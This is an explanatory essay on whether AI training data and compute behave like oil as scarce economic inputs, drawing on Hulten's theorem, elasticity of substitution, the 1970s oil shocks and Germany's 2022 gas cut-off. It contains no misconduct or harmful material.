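# Oil, Data and Growth: When an AI Economy Can Replace a Scarce Input

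## The comparison between oil and AI's inputs

An input is anything a producer uses to make something else. Oil is an input to transport, plastics and farming. The main inputs to artificial intelligence (AI) are the data a system learns from, the computing power that processes it, the electricity that runs the computers, and the researchers who design the systems. People have compared data to oil since 2006, at first to make a point about marketing and later to forecast that AI will slow down because its data is running out. Economists are familiar with similar forecasts about coal, oil and metals. Whether such a forecast comes true depends mostly on how far people can find more of the scarce input or replace it with something else.

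### What goes into a language model

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, a unit that is on average somewhat shorter than a word. In pre-training, the first and broadest stage of training, developers have the model predict each next token in a very large collection of text. After wrong predictions, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections inside the model so that later predictions are slightly better. In post-training, developers then refine the model using worked examples, people's ratings of its answers, and mathematics or programming problems whose solutions a computer can check.

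Pre-training takes the most data, and it also takes a great deal of hardware. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes runs that last weeks or months and use tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Writers on the subject count the inputs in slightly different ways. CSET's *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, lists data, algorithms and computing power, or "compute", as does Oderinwale and Kazlauskas's *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2026). The *International AI Safety Report* lists specialised labour instead of algorithms, which is much the same, since researchers produce the algorithms. Electricity is usually counted as part of compute, because chips need it to run. There is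 a case for counting it separately, though, because data centres use so much of it. CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil*, from a Washington think tank, puts them at 4.4 per cent of American power use in 2023 and cites a projection that this share will triple by 2028.

### From crude oil to fossil fuel

The British mathematician Clive Humby gave a speech called "Data is the new oil" to a conference of the Association of National Advertisers in 2006, according to *Data as a commodity*, a page from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator. His comparison was about processing, not scarcity. The University of Sheffield's *Clive Humby*, a profile of its visiting professor, describes it in terms of refining, distilling and making by-products. The explanation usually given with the slogan comes from another writer, Michael Palmer. *Halo Data* (2023), a book on the value of data, quotes his blog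 post of November 2006, which begins "Data is just like crude". Palmer argued that a company gets nothing from raw data until it has broken the data down and analysed it, just as crude is of little use until a refinery has turned it into fuel, plastic and chemicals.

A decade later the emphasis had moved from refining to wealth and power. *The world’s most valuable resource is no longer oil, but data* (2017), an editorial in The Economist about antitrust law, called data "the oil of the digital era". It noted that Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft had together made more than $25 billion of net profit in the first three months of that year. Some people wanted to break these companies up, as the American authorities had broken up Standard Oil a century before, but The Economist opposed this. *Data as oil, infrastructure or asset?* (Nolin, 2019) examined the metaphors that people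 use for the economic value of data and found that the oil comparison was the most common. That comparison suggests that whoever owns data could become very rich, whereas describing data as infrastructure suggests that the profit goes to those who process it.

Early critics mostly objected that the slogan implied data was scarce, an objection that seems odd now. The BBC's *Data is not the new oil*, a reply to The Economist's coverage, called data "virtually infinite" and said it was more like sunlight. The World Economic Forum's *You may have heard data is the new oil. It's not* (2018) predicted that the world would create 40 zettabytes (40 trillion gigabytes) of data in the following two years. It advised readers to respond to the slogan by asking, rhetorically, "when the earth will have no more data to extract".

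Nearly seven years later, Ilya Sutskever, the former chief scientist of OpenAI, more or less gave one in a December 2024 talk at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference. Computing's *Genuinely intelligent AI will be unpredictable, warns former OpenAI chief scientist* outlines his argument. Pre-training had worked by making models, computers and datasets bigger together. Compute is still growing through better hardware and larger clusters, but data is not, because "we have but one internet". Sutskever therefore called data "the fossil fuel of AI" and said that the field had reached "peak data" and that pre-training in its present form would end. He expected its successors to include agents (systems that act on their own towards a goal) and synthetic data (training material made by models or programs rather than people).

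"Peak data" is a play on "peak oil", the point at which the world's oil output reaches its maximum and begins to fall. The comparison is inexact because an oil field's output falls as its oil is used up, whereas a text is still there after a model has trained on it. Sutskever described a supply of text that had stopped growing while computing power kept growing, so text became scarce relative to the computing power available to process it.

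He was also more careful in November 2025, when he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that the data is "very clearly finite" and that pre-training will run out of it "at some point". He mentioned signs that Google had found a way to get more out of pre-training for its Gemini models. Going by what people were posting online, he thought companies were by then spending more compute on reinforcement learning than on pre-training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and a score for each attempt steers its training. So the claim covers one kind of data and one stage of training. Progress after the talk fits that narrower reading. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that since January 2025 improvements had come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer when they answer.

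Some writers have applied the comparison to compute. *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, from the policy institute IAPS, likens compute to oil and steelmaking capacity because it is scarce, concentrated and possible to control. It concedes that others regard compute as just one input among several, or as a commodity too abundant to control. In 2026 CSIS quoted the claim in the Pax Silica Declaration, an American diplomatic initiative on supply chains, that compute and the minerals it depends on are to this century what oil and steel were to the last. This comparison differs from Sutskever's because chips are manufactured, and the worry is that somebody may cut off the supply or that factories cannot keep up with demand.

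Oil also comes up in a political argument about the "resource curse", in which countries that live off the sale of oil or minerals can end up with slow growth, corruption or unaccountable rulers. One common explanation is that a government with oil income has little need to tax its citizens, and so little need to bargain with them. *If Big Data is “the new oil” then we’re the wells*, a blog post from Memex, similarly complains that people who repeat the slogan forget that oil wealth has gone overwhelmingly to a few, including ruling elites. Who receives the revenue from AI is also a serious question, but it is separate from the economics of scarce inputs, which studies what firms and households do when they cannot get enough of a resource they use.

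### The basic terms, in a bakery

An input is anything a business pays for to make its product, and its cost share is the spending on it divided by the value of what the business produces. A bakery that sells $1,000 worth of bread a day might spend $400 on wages, $150 on flour, $60 on gas and electricity and $10 on yeast, with the rest going to rent, equipment and the owner's profit. Labour's cost share would then be 40 per cent and yeast's would be 1 per cent. For a whole country, an input's cost share is a year's spending on it divided by GDP, the value of everything the country produces in that year.

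Suppose a baker buys flour from two mills and one of them doubles its price. She moves most of her order to the other mill and ends up spending less at the expensive one than she did before. The two flours are substitutes. If the price of yeast doubles, she still has to buy about as much of it, because more flour will not make a loaf rise. Her yeast bill nearly doubles, and yeast goes from 1 per cent of her costs to almost 2. Yeast and flour are complements. In general, an input has good substitutes if a rise in its price makes people cut back so much that its share of costs falls, and it is a complement to the other inputs if its share rises. Many cases lie near the line between the two. For example, a mixing machine can do part of a baker's work but not all of it.

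An input can also be easier to replace given more time. If yeast deliveries stopped tomorrow, the bakery would have no ordinary bread to sell. But within a week or two, the owner could grow a sourdough culture from flour and water and start baking again, although the bread would take longer to make and be somewhat different.

A bottleneck is the input whose shortage limits output while the other inputs are plentiful. If a bakery has customers queuing but its oven holds only forty loaves, the oven is the bottleneck, and more flour or another worker would not increase output. If the owner buys a second oven, the bottleneck moves, perhaps to the baker's hours or the flour. Sutskever's account of AI resembles a bakery that adds ovens every year while its flour deliveries stay the same, because computing power keeps growing and the supply of data does not.

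### Four claims that people run together

Calling data the new oil can mean that data is valuable, that the economy cannot do without it, that it is running out, or that higher prices will increase its supply. Evidence for one of these claims is often not evidence for the others.

The claim that data is valuable is the easiest to accept, though the usual evidence for it is weaker than it looks. The profits that The Economist listed came from search engines, phones, warehouses and a strong market position as well as from data, so they don't measure what the data alone would sell for. An input's value is also little evidence that production depends on it, since gold is valuable and most of the world's production would continue without it.

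The claim about dependence is much stronger. Economists call an input essential if output falls to zero without it, however much there is of everything else. Air is essential to the bakery but costs nothing, so an essential input can have no market value. With AI there are two links to check, from data to AI and from AI to the rest of the economy. A language model with no text to learn from would be useless, but nobody expects the text to vanish, so the practical question is what happens when the supply stops growing. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas see data and compute as complements at the frontier, where the best models need huge amounts of both, but also as partial substitutes, since a developer can use compute to generate synthetic data. They add that nobody has yet measured how strong either effect is. As for the second link, if training data stopped growing, existing models would keep running,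 whereas an economy that lost its oil would lose transport within weeks.

Judging by the numbers, I think the critics of 2018 and Sutskever were counting different things, which is why they seem to flatly contradict each other on whether data is running out.

The World Economic Forum counted everything that anyone or anything records as data. For example, it said that if a quarter of San Francisco's 470,000 registered cars drove themselves, they would produce as much data in a year as some 300 million internet users. Sutskever meant text from the public internet, the kind that has made language models good at language. Both statements can be true, because sensor readings from cars can accumulate without limit while that text hardly grows.

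The claim about prices is in tension with the claim that data is running out. When oil became expensive, companies drilled in places that had not been profitable before, and Ferguson and Levin (2024), in *Is AI About to Run Out of Data?*, expect the same to happen with data. If they are right, only the cheap part of the supply is running out, and the question is how much more the rest will cost. Sutskever's remark about having one internet supports the claim that data is running out, since no price will produce a second one. But a high enough price might still persuade people to write new material, or the owners of private archives to open them.

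## What an input's share of GDP shows and what it hides

Yeast might account for 1 per cent of a bakery's costs, yet the bakery cannot make ordinary bread without it. Similarly, oil and electricity each account for a few per cent of GDP, but almost everything else that people produce depends on them. An input's cost share gives a very nearly correct estimate of the damage from a small shortage. When the shortage is large, that estimate can be wrong by a factor of fifty, and the damage then depends on how easily people can replace the input.

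### Hulten's theorem

In *Growth Accounting with Intermediate Inputs*, Hulten (1978) set out to measure how much an improvement in one industry adds to a country's total output. This looks hard because industries buy from each other. If power stations get more electricity out of each tonne of coal, steelmakers pay less for power, carmakers pay less for steel, and some workers may change industries. Adding up these effects would seem to require a map of every supply chain in the country.

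Hulten proved that it doesn't. Suppose an industry's productivity, meaning the output it gets from given inputs, rises by a small percentage while the country has the same workers, land and machines as before. Then:

percentage change in GDP = (the industry's sales ÷ GDP) × percentage change in its productivity

If electricity companies sell power worth 4 per cent of GDP and become 1 per cent more productive, GDP rises by 0.04 per cent. An industry's sales are its customers' spending, so for an input like oil or electricity this sales share equals the cost share.

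The theorem works because, in a competitive market, an input's price equals the value that the last unit adds to output. A factory, for example, keeps buying electricity until one more kilowatt-hour would add no more to the value of its output than it costs. When power stations produce 1 per cent more from the same inputs, the extra electricity is therefore worth 1 per cent of electricity sales, and GDP rises by that amount.

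People and materials will also move between industries in response, but for a small change these moves add almost nothing, because an hour of work was already worth about the same in every industry. Baqaee and Farhi (2019) prove the theorem in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* by imagining a planner who runs the economy as well as possible. In a competitive economy, each good's market price equals what the planner would gain from one more unit of it.

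The sales of all industries add up to more than GDP, because flour counts once when the mill sells it and again in the price of the bread. So if every industry became 1 per cent more productive, GDP would rise by more than 1 per cent. Hulten explains that this is correct. Bakers would get more bread out of each bag of flour, and they would also have more flour.

The argument assumes competitive markets. In an essay for EconomicDynamics' *Research Agenda* (2021), Baqaee explains that when firms charge well above their costs, customers stop buying while another unit would still be worth more to them than it costs to make. Moving workers into such a firm therefore raises GDP, and an input's effect on GDP can no longer be worked out from sales alone. Baqaee and his co-authors estimate that removing these markups would have raised American productivity by about 20 per cent in 2015, although the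 figure depends on how one measures them.

### Walmart and the power stations

Even with perfect markets, Hulten's theorem applies only to small changes. Baqaee and Farhi compare Walmart with all US electricity production, each with sales of roughly 4 per cent of GDP. The theorem implies that a 1 per cent loss of productivity in either would reduce GDP by about 0.04 per cent. Losing half the electricity supply would be worse than losing half of Walmart, because Walmart's customers could go to other shops, but those shops also need electricity. Multiplying up the theorem's estimate would give the same loss for both.

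The multiplication goes wrong because it applies the share from before the shock to the entire loss. As Walmart shrinks, its customers leave and its share of GDP falls, so each further loss matters less. Each further loss of electricity matters more, because users bid up the price as it gets scarcer, which raises its share. Baqaee's essay treats these changes in share, which Hulten's theorem leaves out, as the central point of the theory.

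Baqaee and Farhi also built a model of the American economy with dozens of industries and compared oil and gas with retail trade, which again have similar sales. Small shocks to the two had about the same effect on output, but large negative shocks to oil and gas did far more damage than equally large shocks to retail. Construction is a bigger industry than oil and gas, and small losses there reduced output more, but very large losses did more damage in oil and gas.

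There are two reasons for this in the model. First, nearly every industry uses oil and gas, so households cannot escape a shortage by buying different products, and firms find it harder to switch inputs than households do to switch products. Second, oil and gas producers use relatively few materials from other industries, so sending them more does little to raise their output.

The harm from a shortage depends a good deal on whether an economy can move resources to where the shortage is. In a simpler example, Baqaee and Farhi let workers change industries freely. A setback in one industry then did only moderate harm, even when consumers could not replace one good with another at all, because workers moved in to make up the lost production. The same setback was disastrous when workers could not change industries.

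In the model, a shortage of oil also hurts the economy more than a glut of the same size helps it, which fits the evidence that oil price rises have affected economies more than price falls. Marginal Revolution's *In Understanding Business Fluctuations Not all GDP is Equal*, an economist's blog post about the paper, notes that rapid increases in the oil price came before almost all American recessions. That pattern was always hard to explain given the modest size of the oil industry.

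### The oil shocks of the 1970s

For a large shock, Baqaee and Farhi replace the share in Hulten's formula with the average of the share before and the share after:

percentage change in GDP ≈ ½ × (share before + share after) × percentage change in the input

Baqaee and Farhi applied this to the oil crises of the 1970s. OPEC, the cartel of oil-exporting countries, restricted supply from 1973, and the price of a barrel rose from $3.50 in 1972 to $11 in 1974. It peaked at $37 in 1980, after further restrictions in 1979 and after the Iranian revolution and Iraq's invasion of Iran. Spending on crude oil rose from 1.8 per cent of world GDP in 1972 to 7.6 per cent in 1979. Baqaee and Farhi put the cut in supply at 13 per cent, the amount by which oil production fell below its long-run trend between 1973 and 1980.

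Hulten's formula with the 1972 share gives a loss of 1.8 per cent of 13 per cent, or 0.23 per cent of world output. Using the average of the two shares, 4.7 per cent, gives a loss of 0.61 per cent. Baqaee and Farhi admit that the 13 per cent figure is debatable, but averaging the shares makes the loss 2.6 times as large whatever the size of the shock.

The 0.61 per cent is probably still too low. It leaves out responses that deepen a downturn, such as people working less and firms putting off investment, and Baqaee and Farhi expect that these made the full loss greater.

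The averaging rule is hard to use for forecasting because it requires the input's share of GDP after the shock, which nobody knows until the shock has happened. An economist in 1972 would have had to guess oil's later share, and a sensible guess would have depended on how easily the world could manage with less oil.

### A formula for the cost of a shortage

The elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), measures how easily users can replace one input with another. If oil becomes 1 per cent more expensive relative to everything else and users cut their oil use by half a per cent relative to everything else, σ is 0.5. If they cut it by 2 per cent, σ is 2. Inputs are complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1. At σ = 0, users need the inputs in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes.

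The simplest formula that contains σ is the CES production function, short for "constant elasticity of substitution". With one scarce input and a fixed amount of everything else, it is:

y = [s·x^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−s)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here x is the amount of the scarce input as a fraction of what it was before the shortage, y is output as a fraction of what it was, and s is the input's cost share at the start. (At σ = 0 and σ = 1 the formula involves dividing by zero, and one uses the values that it approaches. At σ = 0, output falls in step with the input. At σ = 1, y = x^s.)

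Moll, Schularick and Zachmann (2023) used this formula in *The Power of Substitution* with a share of 1 per cent, roughly that of natural gas in Germany before Russia cut off its supplies. For a 20 per cent cut, x = 0.8. With a very low σ of 0.05, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is −19, and 0.8 to the power −19 is about 69.4. Multiplying by the share of 0.01 and adding 0.99 gives 1.684. Raising that to the power −1/19 gives 0.973, so output falls by 2.7 per cent. At σ = 0, the same cut would reduce output by 20 per cent.

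The table below shows the loss of output for other values, calculated in the same way. The input's cost share starts at 1 per cent, and the last column shows the share after the 20 per cent cut.

| σ | Input cut by 20% | Input cut by 50% | Input gone entirely | Cost share after the 20% cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.05 | 2.7% | 36% | 100% | 41% |
| 0.5 | 0.25% | 1% | 100% | 1.25% |
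| 1 | 0.2% | 0.7% | 100% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 0.6% | 2% | 0.9% |

Moll and colleagues emphasise how much difference a tiny amount of substitution makes. Raising σ from 0 to 0.05 reduces the loss from a 20 per cent cut in the input by almost a factor of ten. They explain that the input is such a small part of production that a little flexibility greatly reduces the loss. The loss also depends on the input's starting share. If that share were 2 per cent instead of 1, the loss at σ = 0.05 would be about 4.5 per cent.

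But the next column shows that a larger cut can do far more damage. At σ = 0.05, a 50 per cent cut reduces output by 36 per cent, thirteen times as much as a 20 per cent cut does. This is because, with these numbers, output per unit of the input can never rise more than 27 per cent above its starting level, however high the price goes. Users achieve most of that increase in adjusting to the first 20 per cent or so of the cut, and after that output falls nearly in proportion to the input. At σ = 0.5, output per unit could in principle rise a hundredfold, so losing half the input reduces output much less.

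The column for total loss shows that an input is essential in the CES formula whenever σ is 1 or less, because output is zero without it. But calling an input essential tells us little about the effect of losing only part of it. At σ = 1, an economy could lose 99 per cent of such an input and still produce more than 95 per cent of its previous output, while at σ = 0.5 the same loss would halve output. An input is dispensable only when σ is above 1, and at σ = 2 losing all of it would reduce output by just 2 per cent. Nobody expects training data to vanish, so the partial cuts are the relevant ones for it.

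The oil figures give a rough estimate of σ for an important input over a few years. For a 13 per cent cut to raise oil's share from 1.8 to 7.6 per cent, σ has to be about 0.08. The CES formula then gives a loss of about 0.5 per cent of world output. This is a little below the 0.61 per cent from averaging the two shares, because the share rises slowly at first and faster later. Buyers in 1979 may have paid extra because they feared further cuts, which would make this estimate of σ too low.

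A more basic problem is that σ may not be constant. A factory might easily save its first tenth of gas by fixing leaks and lowering thermostats, but need the rest for a furnace that runs on nothing else. A σ that fits the first few per cent of a shortage could be badly wrong for the next thirty.

### Why a rising cost share points to a bottleneck

When yeast doubled in price, its share of the bakery's costs rose because the baker had no good replacement for it. Under the CES formula, a 1 per cent fall in an input relative to output raises its price by about 1/σ per cent, where σ is the elasticity of substitution. At σ = 0.5, the price rises by about 2 per cent, so the input's share of output rises by about 1 per cent of its former level. At σ = 1, the price rise offsets the fall in quantity and the share doesn't change. At σ = 2, the price rises by only about half a per cent, so the share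 falls.

After a shortage, the input's new share of GDP measures how much a small further loss would reduce output, because Hulten's theorem applies again at the economy's new position. In the example with σ = 0.05, losing the first 1 per cent of the input reduces output by about 0.01 per cent. After the 20 per cent cut, the share is 41 per cent, and losing another 1 per cent of the input reduces output by about 0.41 per cent.

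The averaging rule also provides a check on alarming forecasts. Suppose someone predicts that a 20 per cent cut in an input with a 1 per cent share will reduce output by 10 per cent. For that to happen, spending on the input would have to rise to over 90 per cent of everything produced. Moll and colleagues recommend testing every such forecast this way. They consider it unreasonable to suppose that gas could reach even 20 per cent of national spending. By that standard, σ = 0.05 is already too pessimistic for a 20 per cent cut, since it implies a share of 41 per cent and a fiftyfold price increase.

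An input's share of GDP can rise because the input is scarce or because it is abundant, so one has to look at its price as well. If the price is falling and people still spend a growing share of their money on the input, they are finding new uses for it and substituting it for other things. Spending on computing power, for example, could grow because each calculation has become cheaper or because chips are scarce.

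An input's cost share is also a better guide to its importance when someone pays for the input. AI developers took much of their training text from the internet without paying for it, so data's cost share could be close to zero however important data is.

With those provisos, cost shares would be useful evidence about AI, but there isn't much of it yet. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) studies whether AI systems that help with AI research could make progress speed up by itself. Among the biggest unknowns, it lists the fractions of AI companies' research spending that go to people, data and computing power for experiments. If the companies minimize their costs, those fractions show roughly how much a little more of each input would add. They could not show how far progress would continue if one input grew enormously and the others didn't.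 The paper therefore treats the inputs' effects as changeable, because a shortage of researchers, computing power or data could weaken them as AI improves.

The CES formula also implies that an unlimited supply of a complement would raise output by only a limited amount, which matters for how much unlimited software could add to growth.

### The dispute over energy's cost share

Some economists and physicists think the whole approach undervalues energy. They belong mostly to ecological economics, a school that treats the economy as a physical system subject to the laws of thermodynamics. In *Thermodynamic Laws, Economic Methods and the Productive Power of Energy*, Kümmel, Ayres and Lindenberger blame energy's minor role in standard growth theory on one assumption, which they and other critics call the cost-share theorem. It says that an input's share of costs equals its output elasticity,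 the percentage by which output rises when 1 per cent more of the input is used. If an input makes up 5 per cent of costs, for example, 1 per cent more of it will raise output by 0.05 per cent.

In *How energy conversion drives economic growth far from the equilibrium*, Kümmel and Lindenberger (2014) report that in rich countries in the second half of the twentieth century, labour received about 70 per cent of total costs, capital about 25 per cent and energy about 5 per cent. During the first oil crisis, between 1973 and 1975, energy use in industrial countries fell by up to 7 per cent. If energy's elasticity were equal to its cost share, 0.05, a 7 per cent fall should have reduced output by 0.35 per cent, but output fell by up to ten times as much.

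They then estimated the elasticities without using cost shares, by fitting a production function to decades of data on output, capital, labour and energy. For energy they got 0.35 in the United States, 0.47 in West Germany (including the reunified country after 1990) and 0.73 in Japanese industry. For labour they got between 0.09 and 0.15, far below its share of costs. They report that Ayres and Warr found similar values for the United States over almost the whole twentieth century, using a measure of the useful work obtained from energy instead of the raw amount. When energy is given this much weight, it accounts for most of the growth that economists usually attribute to "technological progress".

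One objection is that if energy added seven or more times what it cost, a profit-seeking firm would buy more of it and employ fewer people. Kümmel and Lindenberger reply that firms would like to but can't. A machine can take only as much power as it was designed for, and at any given time technology limits how many workers a firm can replace with machines. These limits keep firms far from the cheapest mix of inputs, so the price of energy doesn't measure what energy contributes.

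Kümmel and Lindenberger's argument has some merit, but it proves less than they want it to. As they point out, extra energy adds nothing if all the machines are already running at full power. But losing energy leaves machines idle. That describes an input with a σ close to zero, where a loss can cut output sharply even when an increase would add almost nothing. A single elasticity for energy, whether high or low, hides this difference.

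Mainstream economists can explain a good part of the damage from the 1970s oil shocks in the same way. Hulten's theorem was never meant for shocks that large, and Baqaee and Farhi nearly tripled the estimated damage by letting oil's share of GDP change, without assuming that firms couldn't adjust or that prices were wrong. They note that other economists have tried to explain the rest with market frictions.

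The estimates from long-run data are harder to assess. The fits are extremely close, but output, capital and energy use grew together for most of the period, so the fits are weak evidence about which of them caused the growth. Growth also raises energy use, because people in richer countries buy more cars and heat more rooms. The American estimate for labour is 0.14 with a margin of error of 0.14, and the Japanese one is 0.09 with a margin of 0.09. These figures cast further doubt on the method, because they imply that a country could lose a tenth of its working hours with hardly any loss of output. In support of the ecological economists, however, *The Role of Energy in Economic Growth* (Stern, 2010) reviews studies of timing and finds that past energy use helps predict later GDP once researchers account for capital and other inputs. So the influence probably doesn't run only from growth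 to energy.

Stern criticises both sides and offers what may be the best way to reconcile them. He agrees with the ecological economists that energy is essential, because moving or transforming anything takes some minimum amount of it. He also points out that a production function with σ = 1, the type economists use most, is inconsistent with this minimum. It requires some energy, but enough machines can reduce that amount to almost nothing without lowering output. A σ well below 1 is closer to the physics because it limits how much output a unit of energy can produce.

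Stern's own model is the CES formula with energy as one input and the usual mixture of labour and capital as the other. When energy is scarce, it holds back the whole economy. When it is plentiful, growth depends mostly on better technology and more capital, much as in the standard theory without energy. Stern supports this with figures from Sweden, where the cost of energy fell from about 90 per cent of GDP in 1800 to close to 10 per cent recently. As a share of all production, including the goods that firms use up in making other goods, which GDP leaves out, the 1800 figure was 50 per cent. As energy became abundant, its share would have stayed the same if σ were 1 and risen if σ were above 1.

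On this view, energy's share of GDP is small today because energy is abundant. Critics of the ecological economists are right that the share is a fair measure of what a little more or less energy would do to GDP now, but the ecological economists are right that it is a very poor measure of what would happen if most of that energy went away.

Ayres, van den Bergh and colleagues (2013), in *The underestimated contribution of energy to economic growth*, conclude that nobody can safely assume growth will continue at its historical rate if energy becomes considerably more expensive. How worried one should be depends on σ for the whole economy, and the evidence on that conflicts. Moll and colleagues argue that σ is larger for a country than for a single factory, because even if no glassmaker can manage with less gas, customers can switch to other materials or buy glass from abroad. Stern, however,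 cites a review of many studies that found less substitution between energy and capital in broad sectors than in narrow ones. He attributes this to the energy needed to make energy-saving machines. In the American forest products industry between 1958 and 1984, that energy offset much of the fuel that firms saved, and in some years all of it.

Both can be right because they concern different kinds of substitution. A country that runs short of gas can import goods that take a lot of gas to make, so that other countries burn the gas instead, but the world as a whole can't import anything.

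## How economies coped when energy supplies were suddenly cut

When Russia stopped sending gas to Germany in 2022, Germany could import replacements, but the closure of the Strait of Hormuz in 2026 left the whole world short of oil. In both cases, output fell much less than the more pessimistic forecasters expected. Cuba and North Korea fared far worse after they lost cheap Soviet oil in the early 1990s, partly because they had few of Germany's ways to adjust.

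### Germany without Russian gas

Before the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Germany bought about 55 per cent of its gas from Russia, and gas met more than a quarter of its energy needs. The Russian gas came by pipeline, and Germany had no terminals for liquefied natural gas (LNG), which is gas cooled to a liquid so that ships can carry it.

Less than two weeks after the invasion, Moll, Schularick and several other economists estimated that losing Russian gas would reduce Germany's output by 1 to 3 per cent in the first year, compared with keeping it, as Moll and colleagues recount. The worst result from their model was a 2.3 per cent loss. They rounded this up to 3 per cent because the model left out some effects that deepen a downturn, such as people spending less after losing income.

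Studies funded by trade unions and business associations put the loss at 6 to 12 per cent. The chief executive of BASF, the world's largest chemical company, asked whether Germans knowingly wanted to "destroy our entire economy". Chancellor Olaf Scholz said on the country's main talk show that it was "irresponsible" to rely on mathematical models that didn't really work.

The argument was mostly about what people called cascading effects. Less gas would mean less glass, then fewer bottles, then less medicine, and eventually hospitals would suffer. This assumed that nobody along the chain could find a replacement for anything.

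The government was worried enough to keep buying, but Russia then cut the supply itself. It reduced the flow through Nord Stream 1, the main direct pipeline, to 40 per cent in June 2022 and later to about 20 per cent. It stopped the flow entirely on 31 August, and explosions wrecked the pipeline four weeks later.

From July 2022 to March 2023, the missing Russian gas amounted to 41 per cent of what Germany normally used in those months. This is less than 55 per cent partly because Russia had already reduced its deliveries, and partly because the period includes the winter, when Germans use more gas. Extra imports from countries such as Norway, Algeria and the United States replaced 33 of those 41 points. Some of this gas arrived by ship at Dutch terminals and reached Germany through the European network. Users cut consumption by 20 per cent, more than the remaining gap required, and about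 half of the gas they saved went into storage.

Industry used 26 per cent less gas than usual, and households and small businesses used 17 per cent less. In August 2022 the economists had expected 26 and 16 per cent. They had also expected power stations to use 45 per cent less, but the actual reduction was 2 per cent. Germany needed its gas-fired plants because French nuclear plants were producing less than usual and a drought had reduced hydropower.

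Production in energy-intensive industries such as chemicals, paper and metals fell by close to 20 per cent, while the rest of industrial production fell only slightly. These energy-intensive industries make up about 16 per cent of German industrial production, and manufacturing makes up about a quarter of the economy, so the direct loss was roughly 0.8 per cent of GDP. The loss could have reached 12 per cent only if the damage had spread through most other industries.

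BASF's handling of ammonia shows how firms stopped the damage from spreading. Ammonia takes a lot of gas to make and goes into fertiliser and many other chemicals. BASF made much less of it at Ludwigshafen in Germany and more at its plants abroad, including in the United States, where gas was cheaper. It also bought ammonia from other countries, so German factories that needed it could carry on. Moll and colleagues cite a study by Mertens and Müller which found that 300 products account for about 90 per cent of the gas that German industry uses, and that these products are heavily traded internationally.

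German GDP grew by nearly 2 per cent in 2022, fell by 0.4 per cent in the last quarter of that year and then barely moved for three quarters. These figures alone can't show which forecasts were right, because the forecasts compared GDP with what it would have been if Germany had still had Russian gas. But if the cut-off had reduced GDP by 12 per cent, GDP would otherwise have grown by around 12 per cent, which is not credible.

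Spending on gas rose from about 1 per cent of national expenditure to around 4 per cent. The economists had calculated beforehand that a fourfold rise, together with a 30 per cent fall in gas imports, would mean a loss of about 1 per cent. Combined with a one-fifth fall in gas use, the rise implies an elasticity of substitution of roughly 0.14, which is low but higher than the near-zero value the 12 per cent forecasts depended on.

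### How much of it was luck

Critics pointed out that the winter of 2022–23 was mild, so people needed less heating. Moll and colleagues found that households saved a good deal of gas even after allowing for the temperature. They also cite Ruhnau and others, who estimated that gas use in the second half of 2022 was 23 per cent lower than expected for the weather. Households began cutting back in March 2022, before higher wholesale prices had reached most of their bills. Germany also had some bad luck that year, including the trouble with French reactors and hydropower.

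The objection about stockpiles is more serious. Germany kept receiving Russian gas for five months after the debate began and used it to fill its storage. If the gas had stopped in March, as some people wanted, the country might have run out in midwinter. Moll and colleagues reply that storage was still about 65 per cent full when the heating season ended, and would have been about 25 per cent full without the Russian gas that arrived between April and August.

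That calculation assumes that Germans would have used the same amount of gas and that other countries would have sold them just as much. An earlier cut-off might have helped by making people start saving gas sooner, but it would also have sent German buyers looking for LNG earlier, when other countries wanted it too. A quarter of the country's storage is a reasonable but not huge margin for such errors.

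Hassan (2023), in *Discussion of The Power of Substitution*, agreed that the economists had been right, but gave much of the credit to good policy. Such forecasts assume that governments will let high prices discourage people from using the scarce input, but governments have often done the opposite. Moll and colleagues explain that Germany paid households and firms a lump sum based on their past gas use. A family that turned down its heating received the same payment and saved the full price of the gas it didn't use. A simple price cap would also have protected the family, but given it much less reason to use less gas. Hassan also credited the investments since 2015 that had connected Europe's gas markets.

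Hassan then looked at what executives of German firms told investors on earnings calls, the quarterly calls in which they discuss results. In the second half of 2022, 157 sentences on these calls were about how the firms were dealing with the gas problem. About 30 per cent of these sentences concerned switching to other kinds of energy, 25 per cent using less and 23 per cent finding other suppliers. Only 8 per cent concerned government help.

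One of Hassan's examples weakens the alarming forecasts. A month after BASF's chief executive warned of the worst crisis since the Second World War, the company told investors that it was preparing to replace gas with other materials and could halve its gas consumption without disaster. Lobbying may explain the difference, but Moll and colleagues also suggest, more charitably, that people who run factories assume the whole economy is as inflexible as a single production process.

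Lasting damage is harder to rule out. The German economy shrank slightly in both 2023 and 2024, and energy-intensive production did not return to its earlier level. Moll and colleagues themselves wrote in 2023 that Germany faced substantial long-run headwinds. Expensive gas is surely one reason for the weakness, but German manufacturers were also losing ground to Chinese competitors, and nobody has cleanly separated the two effects. The forecast of 1 to 3 per cent covered only the first year, so it can be right even if the loss of cheap gas hurts the German economy for a decade.

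### The closure of the Strait of Hormuz

About 20 million barrels of oil a day, roughly a fifth of the world's supply, used to leave the Persian Gulf through the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow passage between Iran and Oman. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran responded by shutting the strait, according to the South China Morning Post's *IMF sees world economy growing just 3% this year amid Iran war* (2026). The International Energy Agency's commentary *How global oil supplies have readjusted to help fill the huge gap* (2026) puts the average flow through the strait from March to May at 2.7 million barrels a day.

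World oil supply fell by 10.1 million barrels a day in March. The World Bank's *Strait of Hormuz disruption sends oil prices surging* calls this the largest oil market disruption in history, and in barrels it clearly was. The loss was about a tenth of world supply, somewhat less than the 13 per cent shortfall that economists use for the 1970s, but it happened within weeks, while the earlier shortfall built up over years.

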